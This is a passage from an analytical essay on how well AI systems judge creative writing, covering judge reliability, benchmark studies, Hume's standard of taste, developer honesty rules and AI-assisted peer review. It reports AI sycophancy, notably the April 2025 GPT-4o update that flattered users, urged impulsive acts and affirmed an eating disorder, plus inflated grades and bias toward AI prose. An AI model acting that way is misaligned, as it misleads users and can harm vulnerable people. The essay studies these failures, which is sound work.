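The benchmark's judges of advertising images reached an *r* of about 0.3 in the mockup phase. The average of ten such judges' scores has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81, which is the expected correlation between their average and that of ten similar judges.

A study can report high reliability even when individual judges often disagree, because researchers who use consensual assessment commonly report the reliability of the pooled ratings. In a panel of ten with a pooled reliability of 0.81, two judges' ratings would typically correlate at only 0.3, so a reader could mistake the higher figure for close agreement among the judges.

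The panel's remaining error limits how well an AI evaluator can appear to do. Even a perfect evaluator, whose score for every story is exactly the common part of the judges' scores, wouldn't match the panel's average exactly, because that average still includes some individual opinion. Its expected correlation with the panel's average is the square root of the panel's reliability, so for ten judges it is √0.81, or about 0.90.

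| Judges on the panel (*r* = 0.3) | Panel's reliability | Highest expected correlation for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

An evaluator that correlates at 0.72 with the average of ten judges therefore has an estimated correlation of 0.80 with their common opinion (0.72 divided by the ceiling of 0.90). It would also do better than most experts, because under the same assumptions an eleventh judge like the other ten would correlate with their average at only about 0.49.

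The ceiling is an expected value, so an evaluator can exceed it by luck on a small set of stories. An evaluator trained on these particular judges can also exceed it legitimately, because it may have learned their individual quirks. That would help it predict the panel without making it a better judge of stories.

If an evaluator flatters every story by adding the same amount to its score, neither its ranking of the stories nor its correlation with the panel changes. To detect this kind of flattery, a tester also has to compare the evaluator's average score with the panel's.

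### What an average can hide

An average score can be stable even when the judges reach no joint verdict. Suppose ten judges grade two stories on a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent). All ten call the first story "competent" (2). For the second, five say "weak" (1) and five say "good" (3). Both stories average 2, although no judge called the second one competent. On Humean Absolutism, if the judges were ideal, "competent" would be true of the first story and false of the second.

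The reliability formula doesn't reveal this kind of split. The ten judges could belong to two schools of five, one that admires plain prose and one that admires ornate prose, with ratings that correlate at 0.6 within each school and not at all between them. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is then about 0.27, and the formula gives the panel a reliability of 0.78, almost as high as before. The formula treats disagreement as individual error that averages out, but here it comes from a stable difference in taste between the schools.

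Choosing a panel can therefore mean choosing a taste, because two groups can each be reliable panels and still pick different pictures. In Cutting's experiments, the preferences of two separate groups of students correlated at 0.80 over the same 25 pairs of pictures, so the students' taste was quite stable. The children's taste was also stable, with a correlation of more than 0.63 between every two age groups, and they seemed to like brighter colours. But the children's preferences had no reliable correlation with the adults'.

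A tester can detect some splits by keeping the individual grades and looking at their distribution, which may be enough to detect gross overpraise. If the six critics in the invented case were a real panel, their average would be 1.8 on the four-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.3. Six similar critics would be very unlikely to average near 4, so the panel would be good evidence against "excellent", though it would be too small to rule out an average halfway between "weak" and "competent".

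A lone dissenter matters a great deal under Humean Absolutism but is harder to interpret. If one real judge in ten calls a story excellent, that judge may have seen something the others missed, or may have made a mistake like that of the wine judges who put the same wine in both the bronze and the gold groups. The only way to tell is to ask the judge to read the story again and explain the grade.

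## Experiments comparing AI evaluators with expert judges

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked ten creative writers to assess 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests of creativity to each story, and the professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the AI stories. When language models applied the same tests, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), the experts agreed moderately on single tests and strongly on the totals, so the models were compared against a fairly consistent standard.

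Newer models do much better on the same stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, arranged them in 144 pairs and asked AI systems which story was better written. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, matched the experts' preference 85% of the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched it 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

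### Choosing the better of two texts

The 144 pairs are part of the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled from five sets of comparisons. Experts made 2,770 of the judgments, and members of the public made the other 1,959. The table shows how often each system chose the text that people preferred. Pangram detects AI-written text, and here it chose whichever text looked more human. The last column is for a small model that the team trained on about 1,000 AI-written passages, each paired with a version that an expert writer had edited.

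| What the pairs compare | GPT-4o | o3 | Pangram | Trained on expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts (1,120 pairs) | 7.5% | 67.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Stories from *Art or Artifice?* (144) | 56.2% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions (1,206) | 37.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Two human texts (300) | 47.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| AI texts judged by the public (1,959) | 55.4% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
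| Average of the five sets | 40.9% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

The averages are misleading because the human text is nearly always preferred in the first set, so a system can do well there by recognising AI prose and marking it down. Pangram estimates only whether a machine wrote a text, yet its average is slightly higher than o3's. Without the first set, the trained model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten percentage points to about four.

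The pairs in which humans wrote both texts are the most relevant to the invented case, where a user wants to know how her story compares with other people's. Each pair consists of a passage by an award-winning author and an imitation by a graduate student of creative writing. Both o3 and the trained model agreed with the experts on about 67% of these pairs, while Pangram did no better than chance.

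A larger test, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses popularity instead of expertise. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one, and it had to be the more recent of the two so that it hadn't had longer to collect votes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more popular story 73% of the time, compared with 56–60% for small open-source models and 78% for models trained on earlier votes from the forum. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. Hume might have suspected that some of them had only the frivolous beauties that please inexperienced critics.

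Whether 67% is a good score depends on how often two experts agree. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 readers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing compare short literary passages. Their agreement about which passage was better written had a kappa of 0.41, which, with only two options, means that two readers chose the same passage at least 70% of the time. The passages were not those in the benchmark, but the figure suggests that o3 agrees with experts almost as often as experts agree with one another. Because experts' choices are partly noise, even a perfect evaluator would score well below 100%.

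### Grading stories, poems and pictures

Evaluators that can compare two texts may still be poor at grading a single one, which is what the user in the invented case asked for. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 by five recent AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Human raters and one open-source language model scored the stories out of 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, with the authorship hidden.

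On the human-written stories, the model's creativity scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.23 with human scores. If there were no ties, this would mean the model ordered about 60% of story pairs the same way people did. For surprise, the correlation was 0.01.

The grades themselves were even further apart. People gave the human-written stories an average of 3.16 for creativity, while the model gave them 4.90. It gave every AI-written story a 5, although people rated those 3.27 on average. The model was not responding to an author, so these inflated grades are probably the closest thing it has to a private assessment. If it told an author that her middling story was excellent, the praise would match that assessment but be wrong.

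AI evaluators have done better with poetry. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) adapted the consensual assessment technique for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o and had them judge 90 poems. Both models could match a ranking based on where the poems were published more closely than non-expert human judges did. However, that ranking reflects the decisions of many editors, who may never have compared these poems with one another.

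*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) also reports a good match. Two human raters agreed closely about the creativity of Persian literary texts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings were close to their average, while GPT-4o's were less close. The researchers were choosing which of the two models to use as a judge, so the favourable result describes only the better one, and it rests on only two people's taste.

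The closest experiment with pictures tested whether AI criticism is convincing, not whether it is right. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) set up a version of GPT-4o to write critiques of paintings and mixed them with critiques by experts from Smarthistory, an art education website. Readers often had trouble telling which were which, but a critique can sound expert and still overrate the painting. The experts' critiques may also have been harder to recognise because an AI system had rearranged them into the same three-paragraph format. The researchers left out very famous paintings because models tend to repeat what they have absorbed about those instead of analysing the picture.

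### Delicacy

Agreement with a panel doesn't show what an evaluator noticed in a story. Hume's tale of the key in the wine cask suggests a more specific test, which is to put a known flaw in a story and see whether the evaluator finds it.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, did this with plot holes, such as the wound that Dr Watson has in two different places in the Sherlock Holmes stories. They made the flaws in three steps:

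1. A language model picked out a fact from the first act of a story.
2. It rewrote the story as if that fact were false.
3. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

The test contained 207 flawed stories, whose contradictions people had confirmed, and 207 intact ones. The stories averaged 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified stories as flawed or intact 76% of the time. Nine English undergraduates, who judged a sample of 50 stories, were also right 76% of the time. The model was about as good as the students at finding the contradictory sentences, too.

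Students mostly erred by overlooking details, while models more often reported flaws that weren't there, for example when a character was bluffing or when something magical happened in a fairy tale. For Hume, delicacy meant perceiving every ingredient in a mixture, and a critic who regularly reports ingredients that aren't there lacks it.

*What is Good?* (2026) describes the opposite approach, in which researchers removed literary features from texts by authors such as Virginia Woolf and George Orwell and recorded how far an AI evaluator's scores fell. Simplifying the vocabulary had little effect, but damaging the sentence structure lowered scores substantially. Woolf's scores also depended on her narrative voice, while Orwell's did not. Removing all the features together lowered the score by 5.6 points. But noticing such severe damage to a text takes little delicacy of taste.

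Small improvements are a harder test. Chakrabarty and colleagues took passages that expert writers had edited, with about eight edits per passage, and applied the edits one at a time. The median score from the model they had trained rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale with each edit, although its training data included only unedited and fully edited passages. So the model can detect changes of a phrase or two, at least when they are the kind of edit it was trained on.

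### Practice

Language models have processed a great deal of fiction but may have had little practice judging it as experts do. Researchers can give a model some practice by showing it a few expert judgments before asking for its own. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average on the Writing Quality Benchmark from 40.9% to 54.3%, and further examples didn't help.

With five examples, GPT-4o rose from 47.7% to 67.3% on the pairs of human texts, level with o3 and the model trained on expert edits, but only from 37.8% to 40.3% on AI drafts and their edited versions. Five examples are very little practice by Hume's standards, so GPT-4o probably learned which of the qualities it could already detect in the human texts mattered to the experts, rather than learning to perceive new ones.

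For Hume, practice also meant rereading a work after the flurry of a first reading. A model does something similar when it reasons for longer before answering, but this doesn't reliably improve its judgment. In the plot-hole experiment, extra reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 73%. But OpenAI's o3-mini got worse at locating errors at its highest setting, where its reasoning was about five times as long as the story. Fein and colleagues found that training a model to explain its choice before making it lowered its accuracy on *LitBench* from 78% to 72%.

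Researchers can also give AI evaluators the consistency test that Hodgson gave wine judges, because a model can judge a story again without any memory of the earlier session. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 13 models choose between the same literary passages three times. The models mostly repeated their choices, with an average consistency score of 0.78.

### Comparison

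Hume expected that critics who hadn't compared works would praise too freely. The model that Tutone and colleagues tested gave almost everything the top score of 5, so an author could learn very little from receiving one.

Other evaluators are too strict. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of an AI judge on 300 story plots, half of which were creative by human standards. A plot passed if the judge gave it at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all from the creative half, so the judge missed the other 147 creative plots.

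A grade from either evaluator is hard to interpret until we know what grades that evaluator gives other stories. A user could find out by submitting a few published stories along with her own. Ranking stories against each other avoids this problem. In Sawicki and colleagues' study, the models did best when they assessed small groups of poems, perhaps because a small group is easier to compare. However, a ranking can't show that a story is excellent, because every story in the group may be weak. To show that, the group would have to include stories that an expert panel had already graded.

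These studies used different models and texts, so they don't show how much of the trouble comes from asking for grades rather than rankings. A direct test would have one AI evaluator grade and then rank the same stories, and would compare both results with an expert panel's.

### Prejudice

Hume worried about critics who favour a friend or their own age and country. AI evaluators can have other prejudices, such as a preference for length. When Fein and colleagues first paired stories by upvotes, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. They removed pairs until length stopped predicting the winner. A model they trained without this step strongly preferred the longer story. Readers may have good reasons to like longer stories, but an evaluator that judged only by length would encourage authors to pad their work.

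Another prejudice is in favour of machine-made prose. GPT-4o preferred the human text in only 7.5% of the pairs in the benchmark's first set. Chakrabarty and colleagues show a language model choosing an AI-written paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature, and praising the AI version for its emotional depth. The full marks in Tutone and colleagues' experiment went to stories by five different models, which suggests a preference for a style that AI systems share, not only for a model's own work. The prejudice isn't inevitable, since o3 preferred the human text in 67.7% of the same pairs.

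In an experiment by Haverals and Martin, labelling a passage as human-written made both people and AI models more likely to choose it, and the effect was larger for the models. Participants judged which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the other. The models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when they were swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. The difference for human participants was 13.7 points.

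An evaluator could therefore favour AI prose when the source is hidden and mark it down when the source is disclosed. Hiding the source would remove only the second bias.

### Good sense

Good sense, for Hume, includes seeing how the parts of a complex work fit together, which becomes harder as the work gets longer. Ahuja and colleagues repeated their test with 200 fairy tales that averaged 2,703 words, nearly four times the length of the first set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 61%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. But the longest tale was only 4,000 words, and a novel would be a much harder test.

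Consistency is also only a small part of what Hume meant. An ending that depends on a coincidence contradicts nothing in the story, so a critic can't detect it by checking facts against one another. The critic has to see what the ending was supposed to achieve. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that future tests cover coincidences.

Two studies offer indirect evidence of how AI evaluators weigh the parts of a story. In *LitBench*, an evaluator was more likely to choose the popular story when the evaluator's explanation discussed the plot. In Tutone and colleagues' experiment, human ratings of creativity correlated with novelty, originality and surprise. The model's ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration, the amount of detail in a story, and did not correlate with surprise. Such an evaluator might reward a richly described story in which nothing unexpected happens.

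### Human ratings as a joint verdict

An AI system might not need Hume's five qualities if it could learn the verdicts of people who have them. Most chat systems already learn from human verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the chat system to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

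Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, describes this process as "industrializing Hume's standard" because it pools the judgments of thousands of raters. The comparison has some merit, since Hume wanted a joint verdict and a large panel is more reliable than its individual members.

The pooling itself loses information, however. A common type of reward model, which Fein and colleagues also used, gives each text a single score. If two texts have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is:

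*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))*

If 70% of raters prefer the first text, the model learns a gap of about 0.85 between the scores. If raters split evenly, it learns a gap of zero, whether every rater is indifferent or half love the first text and half love the second. A panel's average grade can hide disagreement in the same way.

The more serious problem is that Karim assumes each rater is "presumably an expert". The comparison with Hume depends on that assumption, since Hume's true judges are rare.

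Karim reasons that if the training had captured a universal standard, users should agree about the results. In the experiment, 117 American users of AI rated replies from four chat systems that explained an economic concept, drafted an email to a manager and helped to plan a trip. Participants asked to choose the most beautiful system favoured short, direct replies, while those choosing one for their own use favoured originality and good prose. Participants who rated their chosen system higher for style didn't offer significantly more money for it.

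None of this is strong evidence for or against a Humean standard. Hume expected ordinary people to disagree, so their disagreement doesn't show that the training failed to capture the verdict of true judges. Agreement wouldn't have shown that it succeeded either, because ordinary people might all have liked clichés. An email to a manager is also a poor test of literary taste. It would be more useful to know whether ordinary raters and experts prefer the same texts.

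### Lay readers and experts on the same texts

In a 2024 poetry study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, readers without special expertise couldn't tell AI poems from those of acclaimed poets and, as Haverals and Martin note, preferred the AI poems. The study had no expert panel, so its evidence of expert taste is the poets' reputations. Hume would have accepted that evidence for the older poets, whose work had passed the test of time.

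In a study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written passage in each pair, without knowing which one an AI had written.

When judging writing quality, the trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The corresponding odds ratios, 0.13 and 1.82, exaggerate the difference because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one.

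Suppose a reward model learned from the combined judgments of these readers. Based on the percentages above, trained readers would have to make up about a quarter of the raters for the model to score the human passages higher. With fewer, it would score the AI passages higher, and a system trained on it would learn to write in the style the experts disliked.

Adding more general readers would make their verdict more stable, but it wouldn't make them better judges. Their agreement with one another was very low, with a kappa of 0.08. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, 100 general readers would still have a pooled reliability of about 0.9, the same as 13 trained readers, but the two groups would favour different passages.

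A defender of the general readers might say that the experts were prejudiced. They could have recognised the AI passages by their style and marked them down for it. They also belonged to the group that wrote the human passages, although nobody judged their own work. The more confidently a detector classified a passage as AI-written, the less often the trained readers chose it, and clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect.

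But the same readers changed their minds when the researchers further trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The experts then chose its passages 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The detector identified 3% of the AI passages, compared with 97% before. The experts may have rejected the earlier passages because they were hostile to AI and could recognise its writing, or because they disliked its clumsy style. The further training made the writing harder to recognise and also removed most of the clumsiness, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. On either one, the experts were responding to features of the prose that the general readers did not penalise.

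On some theories, the general readers' preference isn't a mistake. If a story's value depends on its intended audience, as Matthen argues, a system trained on general readers' ratings might be a good judge of stories written for them, though it still wouldn't predict the verdicts of Hume's true judges.

### Training on expert judgments

The obvious remedy is to use expert raters, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with the model in the last column of the table. They tested it on new writing as well as on the benchmark. Other AI systems drafted 100 pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy and produced 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of every piece: the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the trained model scored highest. The model's choice had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for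 the draft.

Overall, the writers' preferences matched the model's scores 66% of the time. Like Hume's critics, the model was more dependable about large differences than small ones. Writers preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

These results show that a model can learn some of what experts value, even from a modest number of examples. But this model learned from edits to AI prose, so it may have learned mainly how experts fix such prose. On the pairs of human texts, it did no better than o3 or than GPT-4o with five examples.

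It was also no better than chance at predicting the public's preferences. A model learns the taste of the people whose judgments it is trained on, whether those judgments are Reddit votes or experts' edits. The choice of raters therefore determines whose taste the model reflects, as the choice of judges does for a panel.

Expert training data can also reflect authors' reputations. To teach their model about good human writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and gave each one 10 out of 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in literary magazines and gave each one 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9, including many whose work it had not seen in training, and gave most AI models between 4.8 and 6.6. It had evidently learned to recognise something these authors share. But the grades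 it was trained on were based on who had written a paragraph and where it had appeared, whereas Hume wanted a critic who would notice when a famous author had written badly.

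## Praise and grading by AI systems in use

An author who wants an opinion on her story will probably ask a general chat system such as ChatGPT rather than a model trained on expert edits. The developers of these general systems publish rules about honesty and feedback, including rules for how a system should reply when it rates a story as merely competent.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version rules out even white lies. When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should give constructive feedback and not be "a sponge that doles out praise". The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce revisions on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but mention no change to the rules on feedback.

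OpenAI's ban on lying covers "intentionally untrue statements", so it applies to an inflated verdict only if a verdict can be untrue. OpenAI's other rules call for candour without settling whether it can. They treat critiques of a user's work as answers to subjective questions, for which the model should explain its assumptions and give reasons. When users ask for an opinion, the model should present it as "inherently subjective" rather than express uncertainty. That rule is a poor fit for an evaluator that predicts critics' verdicts, because an evaluator that can't tell whether critics would say "competent" or "good" has uncertainty to express.

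One of OpenAI's examples shows how little the rules depend on the quality of the work. A user asks for an opinion of a haiku that consists of a time, a hotel room and an order from McDonald's. OpenAI approves of one reply and rejects another, though both call the poem evocative. The approved reply praises the poem at greater length, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that it lacks the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The only fault OpenAI names in the rejected reply is that it doesn't mention the syllables. If ideal critics found the poem flat, both replies would be wrong about it, and the approved one would still follow the rules.

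In another example, a user thinks a definition of the American electoral college is "kind of bad". OpenAI labels the reply "No, I think it's a great definition!" sycophantic, even though it contradicts the user. The approved reply is that the definition is accurate and short, and so probably good for a quick explanation. That reply bases its praise on a purpose and on a fact anyone can check, which is easier to do with a definition than with a poem.

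The rules on fairness come closer to treating a grade as something a system can get wrong. If a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem under the names Mike and Maria, the model must give both submissions the same score. A similar rule for stories would stop a system from raising a grade because the user is the author. But a system could follow that rule and still give every story top marks.

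The rules against lying and sycophancy are also defaults that a user or a company building on the model can override with explicit instructions. A company could tell the model in its app to encourage beginners no matter what they write, although OpenAI's usage policies may forbid using the model to mislead people. An author using that app couldn't tell from the Model Spec how far to trust the app's praise.

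Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty". According to a summary by hugobowne, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, when the company evaluates Claude's adherence it takes honesty to mean being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice", roughly, giving vague answers to avoid displeasing people.

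Only the requirements to be truthful and calibrated depend on whether a verdict can be correct. The rest forbid insincere praise either way.

Both companies allow statements that nobody takes at face value. OpenAI allows a model to invent statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, mentions what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", such as those made when playing devil's advocate. If a user asks a system to play an adoring fan, its praise would presumably count as one.

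### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure to follow such rules happened at OpenAI, whose Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on the following Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, along with several other older models.

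OpenAI trains its models by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, including correctness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't report testing the same update without the new reward.

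The explanation is plausible, partly because authors are, by Hume's standard, poor judges of their own work. Karim compared training on human ratings to forming a joint verdict. A hired rater usually has no stake in the story, but a user who gives a thumbs-up to praise of her own story has one. Millions of such votes wouldn't remove this prejudice, because most authors share it.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Hume would have expected a few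 practised judges to notice something that a larger group missed, although these testers commented on the model's behaviour, not on the accuracy of its verdicts.

It is harder to say whether the praise was false or only excessive in tone. Willison (2025) quotes the company's description of the model as "overly flattering or agreeable", which concerns its manner. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a *Bloomberg* report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT wrote, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." The reply could do serious harm, but it isn't a verdict on the user's work, so no critic's grade could show it to be false.

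OpenAI's account includes neither the work users submitted nor independent grades for it. If the model called most of the stories it received excellent, much of that praise was false by an ideal-critic standard, since most stories aren't excellent. But a model can also gush over a story that is good, and then only the tone is excessive. The public record doesn't show how often either happened.

OpenAI's first statement called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), which implies something like insincerity. The company gave no evidence of what the model privately assessed, and rewarding a thumbs-up could have made the model's assessments more generous instead of teaching it to exaggerate them.

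A tester could have distinguished these possibilities by having both versions of GPT-4o grade the same stories, with and without a message from the author. If the update had raised grades only when the author's message was included, it would have taught the model to flatter authors. If it had raised both sets of grades equally, it would have made the model a more generous judge.

### How OpenAI measures whether its models follow the rules

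After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test each model for sycophancy before release and to treat problems with its behaviour as a reason to block the release. It has since published a broader test of whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document. OpenAI's own GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance.

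GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in practice. Newer models should also score somewhat better because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. There were fewer than three conversations per rule on average, so the overall score is little guide to how well a model follows any single rule, such as the one on feedback.

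The grading model receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance. In one sample conversation, a developer tells the model being graded to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic ones. The note requires only that the reply be a single haiku, so a bad haiku would pass.

The same method could test praise if the note included an expert panel's grade for the user's story. Without that grade, the grading model would have to judge the story itself, and it might be as generous as the model that Tutone and colleagues tested. Guo and Wolfe checked the notes against replies that people had labelled as compliant or not. This shows that the grading follows the researchers' understanding of the rules, but a researcher can understand the rule on feedback and still overrate a story.

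Praise is harder to grade when a model is also expected to be warm. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, notes that OpenAI's rules also cover subjective traits such as empathy and "rational optimism". A reply that finds something hopeful to say about every story might satisfy the rule about optimism but break the one about praise.

OpenAI publishes its more specific safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany its major releases. A system card could cover both false and insincere praise by comparing the grades a model gives authors with a panel's grades and with the model's own neutral grades.

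### AI-assisted peer review

Scientific peer review already produces some of these comparisons. Several reviewers score each paper submitted to a conference, and the organisers rely on the scores when deciding which papers to accept. Some reviewers now use AI to help write their reviews, so the same paper may have scores from reviewers who used AI and from reviewers who didn't.

*The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared such pairs of reviews at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher one 53.4% of the time. The difference was larger, at 0.45 points, for papers that a human reviewer had given the lowest possible score, 1, although the confidence interval was also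 wider (0.13 to 0.78).

Both reviews were of the same paper, so the result can't be due to reviewers using AI on better papers. But it could be due to differences between the reviewers. People who use AI to write reviews may be more lenient, or may have read the paper less carefully and given it the benefit of the doubt. They may also have chosen the score themselves and used AI only for the wording. So the study is better evidence about reviewers who use AI than about how an AI system would grade a paper.

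*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) avoids this problem by using reviews written entirely by AI. It matched each with a human review of the same paper that made the same overall recommendation. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude all gave higher scores than the human reviewers for soundness, presentation and contribution, and reported more confidence in their reviews. Claude's scores for the three qualities exceeded the human scores by the most.

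Because the comparison matched reviews by overall recommendation, it can't show whether AI systems recommend too many papers for acceptance. It does show that they rate a paper's separate qualities more highly than people who make the same recommendation. An evaluator might similarly praise a story's dialogue, setting and pace, then give it the same middling grade as everyone else.

Human reviewers may be too harsh, so higher scores aren't necessarily wrong. Scores from only a few reviewers are also unreliable. If three reviewers agreed only as much as the judges of advertising images did at the mockup stage, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.56. This matters less for an average over many papers, because the reviewers' individual errors mostly cancel out. Peer review can therefore show that one group of reviewers scores higher than another, but is much less able to show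 which papers that group has overpraised.

A reviewer who gives high scores may still find plenty of faults. In 2025 the organisers of AAAI-26, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried AI reviews and surveyed people about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, and that 53.9% found them useful, compared with 20.2% who did not. But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, and 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. In Hume's terms, the AI reviews seem to have had more delicacy than good sense, since they noticed small faults but were less reliable in judging which ones mattered.

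None of these studies shows how the AI system actually judged the work. Reviews are written for the organisers as well as the authors, so a system has less reason to flatter than when an author asks about her own story. If an AI review scores a paper too highly, the system may have misjudged the paper rather than flattered its authors.

Judging a scientific paper is also only partly a matter of taste. A proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's response to it, but the quality of a paper's presentation partly does, and reviewers can disagree about the importance of a sound result. The AI systems gave higher scores for all three qualities, so the higher scores aren't confined to matters of taste. A closer parallel to the invented case would be a short-story competition in which some judges used AI and every story also had grades from judges who didn't.
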